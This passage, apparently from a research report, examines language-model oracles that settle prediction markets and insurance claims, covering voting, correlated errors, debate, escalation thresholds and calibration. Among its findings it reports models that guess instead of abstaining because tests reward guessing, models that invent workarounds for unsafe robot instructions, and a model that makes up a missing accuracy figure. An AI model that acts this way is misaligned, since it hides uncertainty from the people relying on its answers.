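EigenAI's developers claim that their service for running models has solved the computational part. Bankless reports that the service requires identical chips and replaces the standard math software with versions that always calculate in the same order. The developers say that all 10,000 test runs matched. Anyone who doubts an answer can have others rerun the model, and the operator loses a bond if the results differ. The rerun must also use the same pages, since a new search could find different ones.

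*EigenAI* (2026) claims that "correctness can be proven by anyone through mere repetition", but repetition can only prove that the computation was correct, because a model that misreads a page will misread it the same way every time. In Wen and colleagues' test, a version of GPT-4o built for search gave the same answer in all three runs on 86% of the markets but matched the official result on only 71%. The ordinary GPT-4o was less consistent but more accurate.

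A perfectly repeatable model helps only people who can act on what they know about it. Hall's safeguard is that traders who dislike the setup can refuse to trade. Suppose instead that an insured driver damages someone else's car, and the insurer uses a model to settle the claim. The car's owner never saw the policy and can't demand a discount for the model's known faults. If the model predictably rejects claims with little written evidence, the insurer can account for that in its prices, but the owner goes unpaid. A $5,000 cap may also be trivial for the insurer but equal to most of the owner's savings.

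### Small contracts may be harder to judge

Hall's advice to start small assumes that a model's record on small contracts helps predict its performance on large ones, but it may not, because manipulators have more to gain from large contracts. Small contracts could also be harder for a model to resolve, since minor events may leave less evidence to find. If the model's error rate on small contracts were 15% instead of 5%, the expected loss under any cap would triple, and the cap would limit the model to the questions it handles worst.

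This is a conjecture, because Kota doesn't break down accuracy by the amount at stake and Chainlink tested only heavily traded markets. In Mahrous's figures, disputed contracts make up 0.31% of those with a dispute record but 8.6% of the trading volume, so people dispute large contracts far more often. This may not mean that large contracts have more errors, since few people will risk a bond over a tiny contract and many errors there could go unchallenged. An operator with a history of resolved contracts could check the conjecture by comparing error rates across contract sizes.

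### Screening out risky questions

If size is a poor guide to difficulty, a designer might try to identify troublesome questions from their wording. Wen and colleagues tested this by giving four models twelve examples and asking them to predict, from the rules and dates of 549 disputed and 549 undisputed Polymarket contracts, which would be disputed. The best model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, was right 57% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Of the contracts it flagged, 63% had been disputed (its precision), and it caught 34% of all the disputed contracts (its recall).

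The 63% depends on a test in which half the contracts were disputed. In the full data, people had disputed only 558 of 140,582. On the test set, Claude wrongly flagged about 20% of the undisputed contracts. Applying the same rates to the full data gives roughly these numbers:

| | Disputed | Not disputed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 189 | 27,801 | 27,990 |
| Not flagged | 369 | 112,223 | 112,592 |

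Fewer than 1% of the flagged contracts would be disputed. Reviewers would have to read almost 28,000 contracts to find 189 disputes, and would still miss another 369.

Wen and colleagues conclude that the rules contain only weak clues and that disputes mostly arise from later events. Their results hint that the clues are a little stronger than that. GPT-4o was right just 40% of the time, which is too far below chance to be bad luck. Reversing its answers would have scored 60%, better than any of the four models, so it had picked up a real pattern in the rules but predicted the opposite of what the pattern indicated.

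Mahrous trained a simple statistical model on past disputes, and it predicted disputes from the text better than Claude did. The riskiest 5% of contracts by its scores contained 27% of the disputes, whereas Claude would have had to flag 20% of contracts to catch 34%. The two samples differ, though, and Mahrous's model learned from far more disputes. Only about 1.7% of the contracts in its riskiest group were disputed, which is far too few to justify rejecting them automatically, but a platform could use the scores to choose which rules to have someone reread before launch.

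The type of source is one of the clearer warning signs of a dispute. People disputed 0.08% of contracts that settle on a blockchain price feed, 0.15% of those that rely on a sports official and 1.01% of those with no identifiable source. Each additional school grade of reading difficulty was associated with 23% higher odds of a dispute. Contracts with a clause for special cases such as postponement had 3.8 times the odds, probably because their creators already expected trouble. These are correlations, so adding a source or deleting a clause might not prevent a dispute.

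A filter trained on disputes also learns to predict where people disagree, and a model may make its mistakes elsewhere. For example, the rules of the Glen Powell contract were clear, and a filter could not have predicted from them that the search would miss the announcement.

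## Does asking several models make the answer safer?

If a question's wording doesn't show whether a model will get it wrong, a designer can ask several models and take the majority answer. Engineers have long protected computer systems similarly, by running the same program on several machines so that one broken machine can't corrupt the result. These methods work well against broken or dishonest machines, but a model can misread the news without being broken or dishonest.

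### What fault tolerance guarantees

Engineers call each computer in such a system a node. The mildest fault is a crash, in which a node stops responding but never reports anything false. A system that must tolerate *f* crashes needs 2*f* + 1 nodes, so that a majority is still running after *f* of them crash. It acts only when a quorum agrees, here a majority of all the nodes. Any two majorities share at least one node, and a working node won't confirm two different answers to the same question, so the system can't accept both "Yes" and "No".

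Arbitrary faults, also known as Byzantine faults, are harder to handle because a faulty node can send false messages, and different ones to different nodes. Suppose a system has three nodes and one may be faulty. The system can't wait for all three votes, because the faulty node might never send one, so it has to act on two. The faulty node can then vote "Yes" with one working node and "No" with the other, giving both answers a quorum. Adding a fourth node prevents this because the quorum becomes three, and any two groups of three share at least two nodes, at least one of which is working correctly.

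If *f* of *n* nodes may be faulty, the system can count on only *n* − *f* votes. Any two groups of that size share at least *n* − 2*f* nodes. This overlap must be larger than *f* to guarantee that it includes an honest node, so *n* must be at least 3*f* + 1.

Blockchains use this rule to agree on transactions, which nodes called validators check and confirm. Linea's *Finality design* describes a protocol that tolerates up to *f* faulty validators in a set of 3*f* + 1. LambdaClass' *Finality in leanConsensus* describes a two-thirds threshold, under which six votes out of nine are enough. Any two groups of six share at least three validators, so the system is safe if at most two of the nine are faulty.

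A Byzantine protocol can protect an oracle from a dishonest node, but not from a false answer that the model gives to every node. *Connecting Large Language Models with Blockchain* (2024) proposes an oracle in which a smart contract names a model, such as ChatGPT-4, and several nodes each send it the question. The nodes then run a Byzantine protocol to agree on the result. With four nodes, one could invent an answer without changing the outcome. But if the model had read Kota's ten sources on Glen Powell, the honest nodes would all have reported "No", and the protocol would have recorded that false answer.

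The fault-tolerance guarantee holds only if fewer than a third of the nodes are faulty. Running a different model on each node and counting a wrong model as a faulty node doesn't ensure this, because a missing article can make all the models wrong.

### The arithmetic of a majority vote

The argument for using different models comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, an 18th-century French mathematician. He showed that if each voter is right more than half the time and voters make mistakes independently, a majority is right more often than a single voter, and its chance of being right approaches 100% as the group grows.

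If three models are each right 82% of the time and their errors are independent, all three are right 55.1% of the time (0.82³) and exactly two are right 36.3% of the time (3 × 0.82² × 0.18). A majority vote would therefore be right 91.4% of the time, which cuts the error rate by about half, from 18% to 8.6%.

Kota tested this with the three models described earlier, whose individual scores ranged from 81.2% to 82.4%. A simple majority vote scored 82.9%, and a vote that gave more weight to confident models scored 83.4%. Adding two models to the best one gained at most one percentage point, or 12 more correct answers out of 1,189, instead of the nine points Condorcet's formula predicts.

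Even that gain may be luck. Kota calls it significant but reports no test against DeepSeek, the best single model. The published figures imply that simple majority voting fixed 25 of DeepSeek's errors but introduced 19 new ones, a difference that chance could easily produce. Weighting the votes by confidence changed only eight more answers, seven of them for the better.

Combining the models helped so little because they tended to fail on the same questions. If their errors had been independent, all three would have been wrong on about seven questions, but they were all wrong on 114. Llama was wrong on 19% of all questions, but on 77% of those DeepSeek got wrong. Kota measures this overlap with the correlation between two models' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if both models fail on exactly the same questions. The three pairs had correlations of 0.53, 0.58 and 0.69.

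Some of this overlap comes from the test itself, because all three models read the same ten sources. When the sources left out the answer, changing the model couldn't help. Models that searched separately might have had less correlated errors, but Kota didn't test this.

Kota's models were wrong nearly 12% of the time when they agreed. Three independent models, each 82% accurate, would be wrong about 1% of the time when they all agreed. An operator who assumed independence and raised the value limit for unanimous answers could therefore be accepting more than ten times the risk they expected.

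### Why more models don't fix shared errors

Separately written programs can also fail on the same inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson published an experiment in which students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program from the same specification. Across a million test cases, different versions failed on the same cases far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. Some parts of the problem were hard for many of the programmers, even though they had worked separately.

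*Odds Law* (2026) proves that, as a committee grows, its error rate approaches the share of questions on which shared causes make each voter more likely to be wrong than right. More models therefore still help on a hard question that each model has a 60% chance of answering correctly. On the Glen Powell question, the missing announcement made almost any model likely to say "No", so more models would only have made the wrong answer more certain.

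The same problem puts a limit on accuracy in the model developed by Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. Each voter's judgement combines a part that all voters share with a part of its own. Adding voters averages out the individual parts but leaves the shared part untouched. If each voter is right with probability *p* and their underlying judgements have correlation *ρ*, the error rate of an infinitely large committee is

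Φ(−Φ⁻¹(*p*) / √*ρ*),

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This *ρ* describes the underlying judgements, so it is higher than Kota's correlations, which compare only right and wrong answers. Converting Kota's figures gives a *ρ* of roughly 0.84 and a limit of about 84% accuracy. If that is right, three models had already gained about half of what any number of equally similar models could add.

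Li and Hai also measured correlations among 28 language models that had to approve or reject claims, computer programs and answers to maths and general-knowledge questions. Pairs of openly available models from different families had an average *ρ* of about 0.6. At that level, an unlimited number of models that are each 82% accurate would together reach 88% accuracy, which is less than three independent models of the same individual accuracy would reach.

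Running one model several times helped even less. In Li and Hai's tests, taking the majority of three runs reduced the average loss by 0.001, while majority-vote committees typically had a loss of about 0.6. Their models received all the material in the prompt, so an agent that searches the web afresh each time might vary more. *Model Capability Dominates* (2026) reports that giving one model different strategies for competition mathematics, such as starting with small cases or working backwards, didn't solve the problem either.

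### Do different companies' models make different mistakes?

In the largest study of the question, *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared hundreds of models' answers to multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on one leaderboard with 71 models, compared with 33% if they had picked among the wrong options at random. On another leaderboard, with 349 models, the figures were 42% and 13%.

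On multiple-choice questions, wrong votes can split among several options, so the right answer can win without a majority. A yes-or-no market has only one wrong answer, so two wrong models out of three always outvote the correct one.

Kim and colleagues found that models' errors were more alike when the models came from the same company or had the same architecture. The more accurate two models were, the more their errors matched, even after allowing for those shared features. Better models make fewer mistakes, so replacing old models with new ones should still help, but the remaining mistakes may be harder to catch by voting.

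Models from different companies can still make the same errors. One Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer on 99.87% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public connection between them. After adjusting for ability and task, Li and Hai found no clear link between whether two models belonged to the same family and whether their errors were correlated on bad cases. An operator would do better to compare candidate models' errors on past questions than to choose one model from each company and assume their errors will differ.

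*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) converts the correlation between models' errors into an equivalent number of independent votes. If *k* models have an average error correlation of *φ*, they provide about as much information as *k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*φ*) independent votes. Nine models from seven companies had an average correlation of 0.39 on Kohli's main task, which gives 2.2 votes. By the same formula, Kota's three models are equivalent to about 1.4 votes.

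Kohli's models had to judge how two statements relate, for example whether one follows from the other. The majority view of 100 people counted as the correct answer. The models' combined vote improved little or not at all on the best single model. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a 15-model vote on legal questions scored about six points below the best single model. The table shows accuracy in percent.

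| Test | Models | Best single model | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kota, Kalshi questions | 3 | 82.4 | 82.9 |
| Kohli, statement pairs (MNLI) | 9 | 71.8 | 72.0 |
| Kohli, statement pairs (SNLI) | 9 | 84.2 | 77.7 |
| Kohli, choosing the likelier explanation | 9 | 91.2 | 88.7 |
| *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* | 15 | 90.5 | 84.3 |

At least one of the 15 models was right on 98.4% of the Colombian questions, but an operator without the answer key can't tell which one to believe. Kohli also tried more sophisticated ways of combining votes, but even with access to the correct answers, they closed at most 11% of the gap between the actual vote and what independent models would have achieved.

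These comparisons are a little unfair to voting, because the researchers identified the best model after seeing the results. The best model was Alibaba's Qwen3-32B on Kohli's first set of statement pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on the second. On the first set, an operator who picked one of the nine models at random would have scored 67.5% on average, compared with 72.0% for the vote. Kohli also deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared "errors" may be defensible readings.

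Voting therefore gives some protection against choosing a poor model. If it lowers the error rate by one percentage point, it saves an average of $10 on a $1,000 contract, which is probably far more than two extra model calls would cost.

The voting rule may matter more than the number of models. Li and Hai compared a simple majority with rules that required more or fewer approvals, depending on the loss from approving a bad case or rejecting a good one. Choosing the rule this way, and allowing for correlated errors, reduced the average loss by about 16%. More than four-fifths of the reduction came from accounting for these losses, and the rest from modelling the correlations.

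In a prediction market, a wrong "Yes" and a wrong "No" both send the same pool of money to the wrong side. In insurance, a wrong approval costs the insurer money, while a wrong rejection leaves the claimant without a payout they were owed. Requiring all the models to approve a claim would reduce bad payouts but increase rejections of valid claims.

### Did debate make the answers worse?

Models can also discuss a question before they vote. In Kota's debate design, each of the three models answered the question and explained its reasoning. Each then read the other two models' answers and reasons, with the names removed, and could change its answer before the final vote. This design scored 76.1%, almost seven points below the simple majority and lower than any of the models scored alone.

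Kota blames persuasion, because on an ambiguous question a confident model with a wrong but well-argued answer may persuade another to abandon the right one. In arithmetic, however, the models can check each step, and Kota cites an earlier experiment in which debate raised accuracy from about 70% to 95%.

The numbers don't support this explanation. Only 88 of the 3,567 individual answers changed during the debate, 45 from right to wrong and 43 from wrong to right. The debate design got 81 fewer questions right than the simple majority. Each changed answer can alter the result of only one question, so the 45 harmful changes could account for at most 45 of those 81 questions, even if none of the 43 good changes had helped.

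The answers must already have been worse than in the voting test before the debate began. Working back from the final scores and the number of changed answers gives a first-round accuracy of about 75% for the OpenAI model and about 76% for the other two, compared with 81% to 82% for the same models in the voting test.

Nearly all the extra errors were on questions where the models agreed from the start. In the voting test, all three models gave the same wrong answer 114 times. In the debate test, they did so 198 times before seeing one another's reasoning. When the models disagreed at first, the error counts were almost the same, with 89 in the voting test and 86 in the debate test.

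A change in the instructions is one possible cause. Kota's text describes the first round as identical to the voting test, but the printed prompts differ. The debate prompt told the models to answer "based only on the evidence provided" and asked for detailed step-by-step reasoning, whereas the voting prompt asked them to use the provided evidence but did not include the word "only". If the models in the voting test were filling gaps from memory, the debate prompt's stricter wording could have lowered scores. Nobody seems to have tested this, and something else may have differed between the two runs.

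Persuasion may still have done some harm. The OpenAI model changed 26 right answers to wrong ones and 16 wrong answers to right ones, although a difference that size could be chance. Across all three models, the debate had almost no effect, so an operator would have paid for a second round of answers and gained nothing. The prompt told the models to change an answer only if they found a specific mistake, and they changed just 2.5% of their answers, so the test is weak evidence about debates in which models are freer to reconsider.

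### How GenLayer's validators agree

GenLayer, a blockchain project built around language models, uses voting as its basic decision method. Its documentation cites Condorcet's theorem and describes validators that run different AI models. By default, five randomly chosen validators handle each transaction, and a developer can require more.

A validator chosen as leader does the task and proposes a result. The other validators usually run the same task themselves and compare the results, as GenLayer's *The Equivalence Principle* explains. Two models will describe a football match in different words, so the program ignores the description and compares only the winner and the score. If a majority accepts the leader's result, it goes into the contract. If not, another validator becomes leader and tries again. If the validators still can't agree, the transaction ends as undetermined and the contract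 doesn't change.

Validators submit their votes encrypted, so they can't copy the majority. The documentation also warns developers not to write a validator that checks only the format of an answer, because a leader could then submit a false answer in the right format. These precautions deal with laziness and dishonesty among validators, the faults that ordinary blockchain protocols address.

Condorcet's theorem also requires independent errors, but the example contracts make shared errors more likely. In the football example, every validator fetches the same web page, at an address stored in the contract. If the page gives the wrong winner, five different models can copy it correctly and agree on the wrong answer.

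The comparison rule can itself cause errors. In an example for prices, a validator accepts the leader's figure if its own is within 2%. That tolerance is sensible because prices can move between two readings, but a contract might pay out only if bitcoin is above $80,000. If the leader reported $81,000 and the validators saw $79,500, they would accept the leader's figure even though their own was below the threshold. A developer could avoid this by having validators compare the Yes-or-No answer as well as the price.

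GenLayer also allows validators to judge the leader's answer against the source without producing their own. It recommends this for open-ended work such as summaries and generally advises against it for settling contracts. Kim and colleagues' results support that advice. When they used one model to grade another's answers, it overrated less accurate models because it accepted wrong answers when it made the same errors itself.

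Anyone who disagrees with a result can post a bond to appeal it before it becomes final. According to GenLayer's *Appeals Process*, new validators then join the original group, and the number doubles with each further round until a majority agrees or every validator has taken part.

Larger groups protect well against randomly choosing a dishonest majority. If a fifth of all validators were dishonest, they would form a majority in about 6% of randomly chosen groups of five, but in only 0.6% of groups of ten. Larger groups do much less against shared errors. At Kota's average correlation of 0.6, Kohli's formula gives 1.5 independent votes for five models and 1.6 for either ten or twenty, so an appeal could double the number of validators twice and add almost no new information about what happened.

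Like EigenAI, Gensyn relies on exact reruns instead of a vote, but Gensyn's software is meant to give identical results on any supported hardware. Blockworks' *Gensyn Token Transparency Filing* promises a receipt that lets anyone rerun a decision and "confirm it was reached as specified", but rerunning the same model doesn't provide a second opinion.

### What to duplicate instead

A second model is most useful when the first has misread good evidence, but in many of the failures so far, the evidence itself was missing, out of date or false. Chainlink expects models to share more of their training data as they advance, and it doubts that combining their answers is enough to remove shared biases. It proposes that each node in an oracle network use different sources as well as a different model, but it hasn't published a test of the idea.

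Suppose one search has an 80% chance of finding a report of an event that happened. If three models read the results of the same search, all three will miss the event 20% of the time. If each model runs its own search and the misses are independent, they will all miss it only 0.8% of the time. Real searches would miss the same events much more often than this, especially if they used the same search engine.

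A majority vote would lose much of that benefit. At least one of the three searches would find the report 99.2% of the time, but at least two would find it only 89.6% of the time. One credible report that an event happened is better evidence than two searches that found nothing, so the system should examine the report instead of letting the two "No" answers outvote it. However, one false report could then be enough to produce a wrong "Yes". If each search has a 1% chance of returning a false report, three independent searches raise the risk to about 3%.

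An oracle can answer questions about prices, rainfall or flight times by querying the relevant database directly instead of searching the web. Kota, for example, proposes a price feed for crypto questions. If web pages don't give the price at the right minute, adding a fourth model to read them won't help. A database can also fail, but for different reasons, such as an outage or a faulty entry.

An oracle can also check its answer against market prices, as UMA's Truth Bot already does. Traders who had read about Glen Powell's appearance would probably have pushed the price of "Yes" close to $1, so an oracle about to answer "No" could have detected the conflict and stopped.

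The market price should only raise an alarm, because an oracle that copied it would reward anyone who could push it up just before settlement. If traders expected the oracle to answer "No" by mistake, the price would fall and the wrong answer might pass the check. The price is a weak signal for contracts with few traders, and an insurance claim has no market price.

None of these checks helps much if they all depend on the same source, because a false document or a faulty instrument misleads every model that relies on it, however different the models are. Kota notes that both the voting and the debate designs have this weakness, but didn't test them with false documents. If one model rejected a document that fooled the other two, the system could at least use the split vote as a trigger to escalate the question.

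Comparing the Paris airport sensor with other weather sources could have flagged a problem. But if a contract's rules name one sensor, an oracle can't replace its reading with the average of the others. The oracle can detect the conflict and withhold its answer, if its designers gave it that option.

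## When should the oracle decline to answer?

An oracle that can decline to answer needs a rule for when to do so. Passing a question to a person costs money and takes time, and the person may also get it wrong.

Suppose a wrong answer costs *L* dollars and a human review costs *c*, including the cost of keeping traders' money locked up while they wait. If the model has a chance *p* of being wrong on a question and the reviewer has a chance *h*, answering has an expected cost of *pL*, and escalating has an expected cost of *c* + *hL*. Escalating is cheaper when

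*p* > *h* + *c* / *L*.

If a reviewer is wrong 3% of the time, a wrong answer costs $10,000 and a review costs $100, the oracle should escalate any question on which its chance of being wrong is more than 3% + $100/$10,000 = 4%. If a wrong answer costs only $100 and a review costs $50, the threshold is 53%. On a yes-or-no question, a model that is wrong more than half the time would do better to reverse its answer, so a review at that price is never worthwhile.

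This is the break-even formula for value limits, solved for the error rate instead of the stake. A value limit applies one average error rate to every question. Here the oracle estimates *p* for each question, so it can answer an easy $50,000 question itself and escalate a hard $1,000 one.

The idea comes from pattern recognition, where it is called the reject option. *READY or Not* (2026), a paper on deploying AI agents in companies, credits the optimal rule to C. K. Chow, whose best-known paper on it appeared in 1970. In *Act or Escalate?* (2026), DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju prove a version of the rule for language models, assuming that the human is always right. If the model's confidence is perfectly calibrated, the policy with the lowest expected loss is to escalate to the human whenever confidence falls below 1 − *c* / *L*, where *c* is the loss from escalating and *L* is the loss from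 a wrong answer.

Deciding when to decline is harder because the human error rate also varies between questions. Whether President Zelenskyy's outfit was a suit is a hard question for a model, but a human reviewer may do no better, in which case a review costs money and gains little. Researchers on "learning to defer" address this by training the model and the escalation rule together. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) explains that this approach extends abstention by sending each rejected question to an outside expert. The rule can then learn which questions the expert answers better than the model, but it needs many past questions that both a model and a person have answered.

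### Applying the rule to Kota's results

Kota tested two signals for escalation on the 1,189 Kalshi questions: whether the three models agreed and how confident they were on average. The table divides the questions into three groups, using the median confidence of 0.91 as the cutoff. The last column applies the formula to a $100 review by a person who is wrong 3% of the time.

| Group | Questions | Right | Wrong answers | Review pays if an error costs more than |
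|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agree, high confidence | 563 | 97.9% | 12 | never |
| All agree, lower confidence | 415 | 75.4% | 102 | $463 |
| Models split 2–1 | 211 | 57.8% | 89 | $255 |

The oracle should answer only the first group and escalate the other 626 questions when each question has $10,000 at stake. If the stake is $100 and a review costs $50, it should answer every question, including those where its majority vote is barely more accurate than a coin toss.

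If every question had $10,000 at stake, letting the models answer everything would cost about $2.03 million in errors. Sending everything to people would cost about $476,000 in fees and human mistakes. Following the rule would cost about $370,000. The rule costs less than full human review because the models are slightly more accurate than the assumed reviewer on the first group and avoid the fee.

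When the models split, their confidence was almost no help in predicting whether the majority was right. The majority was right on 56.5% of the confident splits and 58.2% of the others. In the debate test, the models were right 80% of the time when they agreed from the start, but only 57% of the time when they came to agree after reading one another's reasons. An operator should therefore record whether the models agreed before reading those reasons.

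Kota also ranked all the questions by a combined score for agreement and confidence. Answering only the top half gives a selective accuracy of 97.5%. Raising coverage to 75% lowers it to 90.1%, and answering everything gives 82.9%. These averages can mislead an operator choosing a cut-off. By these figures, the models were wrong on about 25% of the questions added between 50% and 75% coverage. With $1,000 at stake and a $100 review, the error threshold for review is 13%. The overall error rate at 75% coverage is only 9.9%, but the added questions are well above the threshold and should go to a person.

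The 97.9% accuracy figure is uncertain, because twelve errors in 563 questions are compatible with a true error rate from about 1.2% to 3.7%. Many of the questions also come in pairs from the same market, and errors within a pair tend to occur together. If that correlation is as strong in this group as in the whole sample, the upper end rises to about 4%, the threshold in the $10,000 example. These data are not enough to tell whether the models are better or worse than a reviewer who is wrong 3% of the time. If the reviewer were wrong only 1% of the time, a $100 review would be worth the money even for the confident group once an error cost more than about $8,800.

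Kota also chose the confidence cutoff and measured its accuracy on the same questions. Using the median limits the risk of overfitting, since it didn't require searching for the cutoff with the best result, but accuracy could still differ on new questions. *READY or Not* recommends choosing the policy on one set of data and testing it on another, which no one seems to have done for an oracle that resolves markets.

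### Where the confidence score comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one, as Kota did. An operator with access to the model's internal probabilities can instead use the probability the model assigned to its answer. An operator can also ask the same question several times, perhaps with different wording, and count how often the answer is the same.

Semantic entropy refines this counting for open-ended questions. The operator samples several answers, groups those that mean the same thing, and calculates −Σ *q* log *q*, where *q* is each group's share of the answers. "Arsenal" and "Arsenal FC" count as one answer, so different phrasing isn't mistaken for doubt. The result is zero if every answer has the same meaning and rises as the answers spread across groups. Yes-or-no questions have only two groups, so semantic entropy ranks them in the same order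 as a simple vote count.

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) compared several measures on a different task, in which a model judges which of two texts people will prefer. The table shows how often each measure scored a randomly chosen right answer above a randomly chosen wrong one, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. A measure at 50% would be no better than chance.

| Measure | Chatbot replies | Summaries |
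|---|---|---|
| Confidence the model states | 55% | 55% |
| Probability of the chosen answer | 64% | 73% |
| Simulated annotators | 72% | 76% |

"Simulated annotators" means prompting the model five times, each time with examples of a different person's preferences, and averaging the results. Jung and colleagues also tried giving the examples random labels, so that they no longer represented anyone's preferences, and still got roughly three-quarters or more of the improvement in calibration. Much of the benefit therefore came from varying the prompt, which an oracle could do with little computation. They also found that semantic entropy performed about as well as the simpler measures but took more computation.

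Stated confidence did much better in Kota's test, where it separated unanimous answers that were 98% accurate from others that were 75% accurate. This is probably in part because a model can check whether news reports confirm an event, but has nothing comparable to check when it guesses people's preferences. Kota also averaged the scores of three models, which may also have helped. Jung and colleagues used models from 2024 or earlier, so their exact figures are weak evidence about current ones.

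A confidence score can be well calibrated and still not help decide which answers to escalate. Suppose a model is right on 82% of questions and gives 82% confidence for every answer. It is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Another model might give 60% confidence whenever it is right and 55% whenever it is wrong. It is poorly calibrated, but an operator who noticed the pattern could separate the right answers from the wrong ones perfectly. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) concludes that calibration is neither necessary nor sufficient for deciding what to escalate, and proposes training models directly to rank their answers by reliability.

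Calibration still matters if the operator puts the model's stated confidence straight into the formula. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that a constant bias moves the threshold by the same amount. If a model overstates its chance of being right by ten points, an oracle set to escalate below 96% will escalate only when the true chance is below 86%. It will then answer questions with up to a 14% chance of error instead of 4%.

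Biases of that size are common, at least in forecasting. On KalshiBench, the five models Nel tested had an average confidence of 74% to 82% but were right only 64% to 69% of the time. When they were more than 90% confident, they were wrong on 15% to 32% of questions. Their average confidence in their wrong answers was 69% to 80%, and the published figures imply that each model was only two to seven percentage points more confident when it was right. Some of these errors were unavoidable because the events hadn't happened yet, whereas an oracle can often look up the answer. An operator should still replace the model's stated confidence with the error rate observed on past questions where it stated similar confidence.

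Nel also concludes that extra reasoning makes calibration worse, mainly because GPT-5.2 had the largest calibration error. As explained earlier, GPT-5.2 probably reported its confidence in its chosen answer instead of the probability of "Yes", which would have inflated that error. Nel also compared different companies' models rather than one model with and without extra reasoning.

### Should the model decide when to escalate?

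A designer could let the model decide entirely by itself whether to answer a question or pass it on. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested this with eight models on tasks such as predicting loan approvals and hotel cancellations. They told each model how accurate a simple statistical rule was on similar cases, and recorded when the model passed the question on. They then estimated how accurate the rule would have to be for each model to pass the question on half the time.

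That point was 53% for GPT-5 mini and 91% for GPT-5 nano, a smaller model from the same company. For two models it was above 100%, meaning they would escalate most cases even with perfect information. Neither size nor model family predicted the result. Switching to a newer model could therefore sharply increase the number of escalated questions, even if the operator changed no rules.

The researchers told the models that an error cost four times as much as a review, so the models should have escalated any answer with less than a 75% chance of being correct. With this information, GPT-5 mini made the cheaper choice 76% of the time, up from 65%, and more reasoning raised that to 87%. A small Qwen model barely improved with the cost information alone, but combining it with extra reasoning raised its rate of cheaper choices from 62% to 79%.

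The researchers then trained the Qwen model to write out the calculation. The prompt contained the accuracy figure, so the model only had to multiply, and it chose correctly in virtually every case, including on a task left out of its training. When the researchers removed the figure, the model made one up, and its score fell to about 84%. Estimating the chance of error is the hard part. An ordinary program can do the multiplication and apply the same threshold whichever model the oracle uses.

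### Why models would rather guess

Language models tend not to abstain, partly because of how developers train and test them. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) argues that most tests reward guessing. If a right answer earns one point and both a wrong answer and "I don't know" earn nothing, even a guess with a 5% chance of being right raises the expected score. If a wrong answer lost three points, guessing would raise it only above 75% confidence. The paper proposes changing the scoring of the main existing tests, because developers optimise for those and would still have an incentive to guess if separate hallucination tests were added instead.

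Kota's test also encouraged models to answer when they were unsure. The prompt told them to use their best judgement if the evidence was ambiguous, and the output format accepted only "Yes" or "No". Kota later proposed adding abstention as a third answer, so that a question with one "Yes" and two abstentions would go to a person.

Allowing a model to abstain doesn't ensure that it will. *AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 sets of questions. Many of the questions had no answer, rested on a false premise or left out necessary details. Larger models were hardly better at declining. Training models to reason step by step made them worse at declining by 24% on average, and they got worse even in mathematics and science, which this training concentrates on.

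Newer tests had similar results. *The Yes-Man Syndrome* (2026) tested six models that can interpret images on 6,069 instructions that a robot should not have carried out as given. The models declined 41% of the time when the instruction mentioned an object that wasn't there, but less than 3% of the time when it could have referred to more than one object. Within OpenAI's GPT-5.4 family, model size made little difference, and more reasoning led to fewer refusals, perhaps because the models used the extra time to invent workarounds.

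Ambiguous instructions to a robot resemble ambiguous contracts in a prediction market. *When do prophets profit in prediction markets?* describes a Kalshi contract on the "top-ranked" AI model that did not specify which ranking to use. A language model could easily pick a well-known leaderboard, find a clear winner there and answer with high confidence.

*PhantomBench* (2026) tests models on concepts that don't exist and finds that their behaviour is a good guide to how they handle rare real ones. An operator could run a simple check on an oracle that deals with obscure events by mixing in questions about invented companies or court cases and seeing how often it gives a definite answer.

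*Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) gives some evidence that reasoning models show internal signs of recognising that a problem can't be solved, but their answers often don't indicate this. A developer with access to a model's internals might use those signs to trigger escalation. The signs may not help with a question like the Glen Powell one, which had an answer that the search missed.

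### How a threshold can carry a guarantee

An operator can choose a confidence threshold that limits the error rate even if the confidence score is poor. Jung and colleagues do this with a calibration set, a random sample of past questions with known answers.

The operator picks a target error rate, say 4%, and an acceptable chance that the procedure fails, say 10%. It starts with a very strict threshold and counts how many calibration questions the model would have answered and how many of those it would have got wrong. From these counts it calculates an upper bound on the true error rate, which is the highest rate at which so few errors would have at least a 10% chance of occurring. If the bound is below 4%, the threshold passes and the operator tries a slightly looser one. The operator stops at the first failure and uses the last threshold that passed.

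The oracle made 12 errors on the 563 confident, unanimous questions, an observed error rate of 2.1%. If the true rate were 3.1%, there would be about a 10% chance of seeing 12 errors or fewer, so the upper bound is 3.1%. This group would therefore pass a 4% target but fail a 3% one. The calculation assumes that the questions are independent and that the operator fixed the order of the thresholds in advance, so it illustrates the method but doesn't certify Kota's system.

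The operator should test the thresholds in a fixed order and stop at the first failure, rather than try hundreds and keep one that passed by luck. This guarantees that, for at least 90% of possible calibration samples, the true error rate on answered questions will be at most the target. The guarantee holds even with a weak confidence score, but the oracle will answer fewer questions because the operator needs a stricter threshold to reach the target.

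Jung and colleagues tested this 1,000 times on judgements of summaries, using 500 calibration examples each time. Their target was for the model to agree with the majority of human annotators at least 90% of the time. Their method met the target in 90.8% of runs and answered 56% of the questions. A simpler method, which used GPT-4 and took the loosest threshold whose observed error rate met the target, succeeded in only 47.5% of runs. An observed error rate just under the limit is about as likely to underestimate the true rate as to overestimate it, so roughly half of such thresholds will miss the target. The simpler method answered 58% of the questions, so the safety margin in Jung and colleagues' method reduced coverage only slightly.

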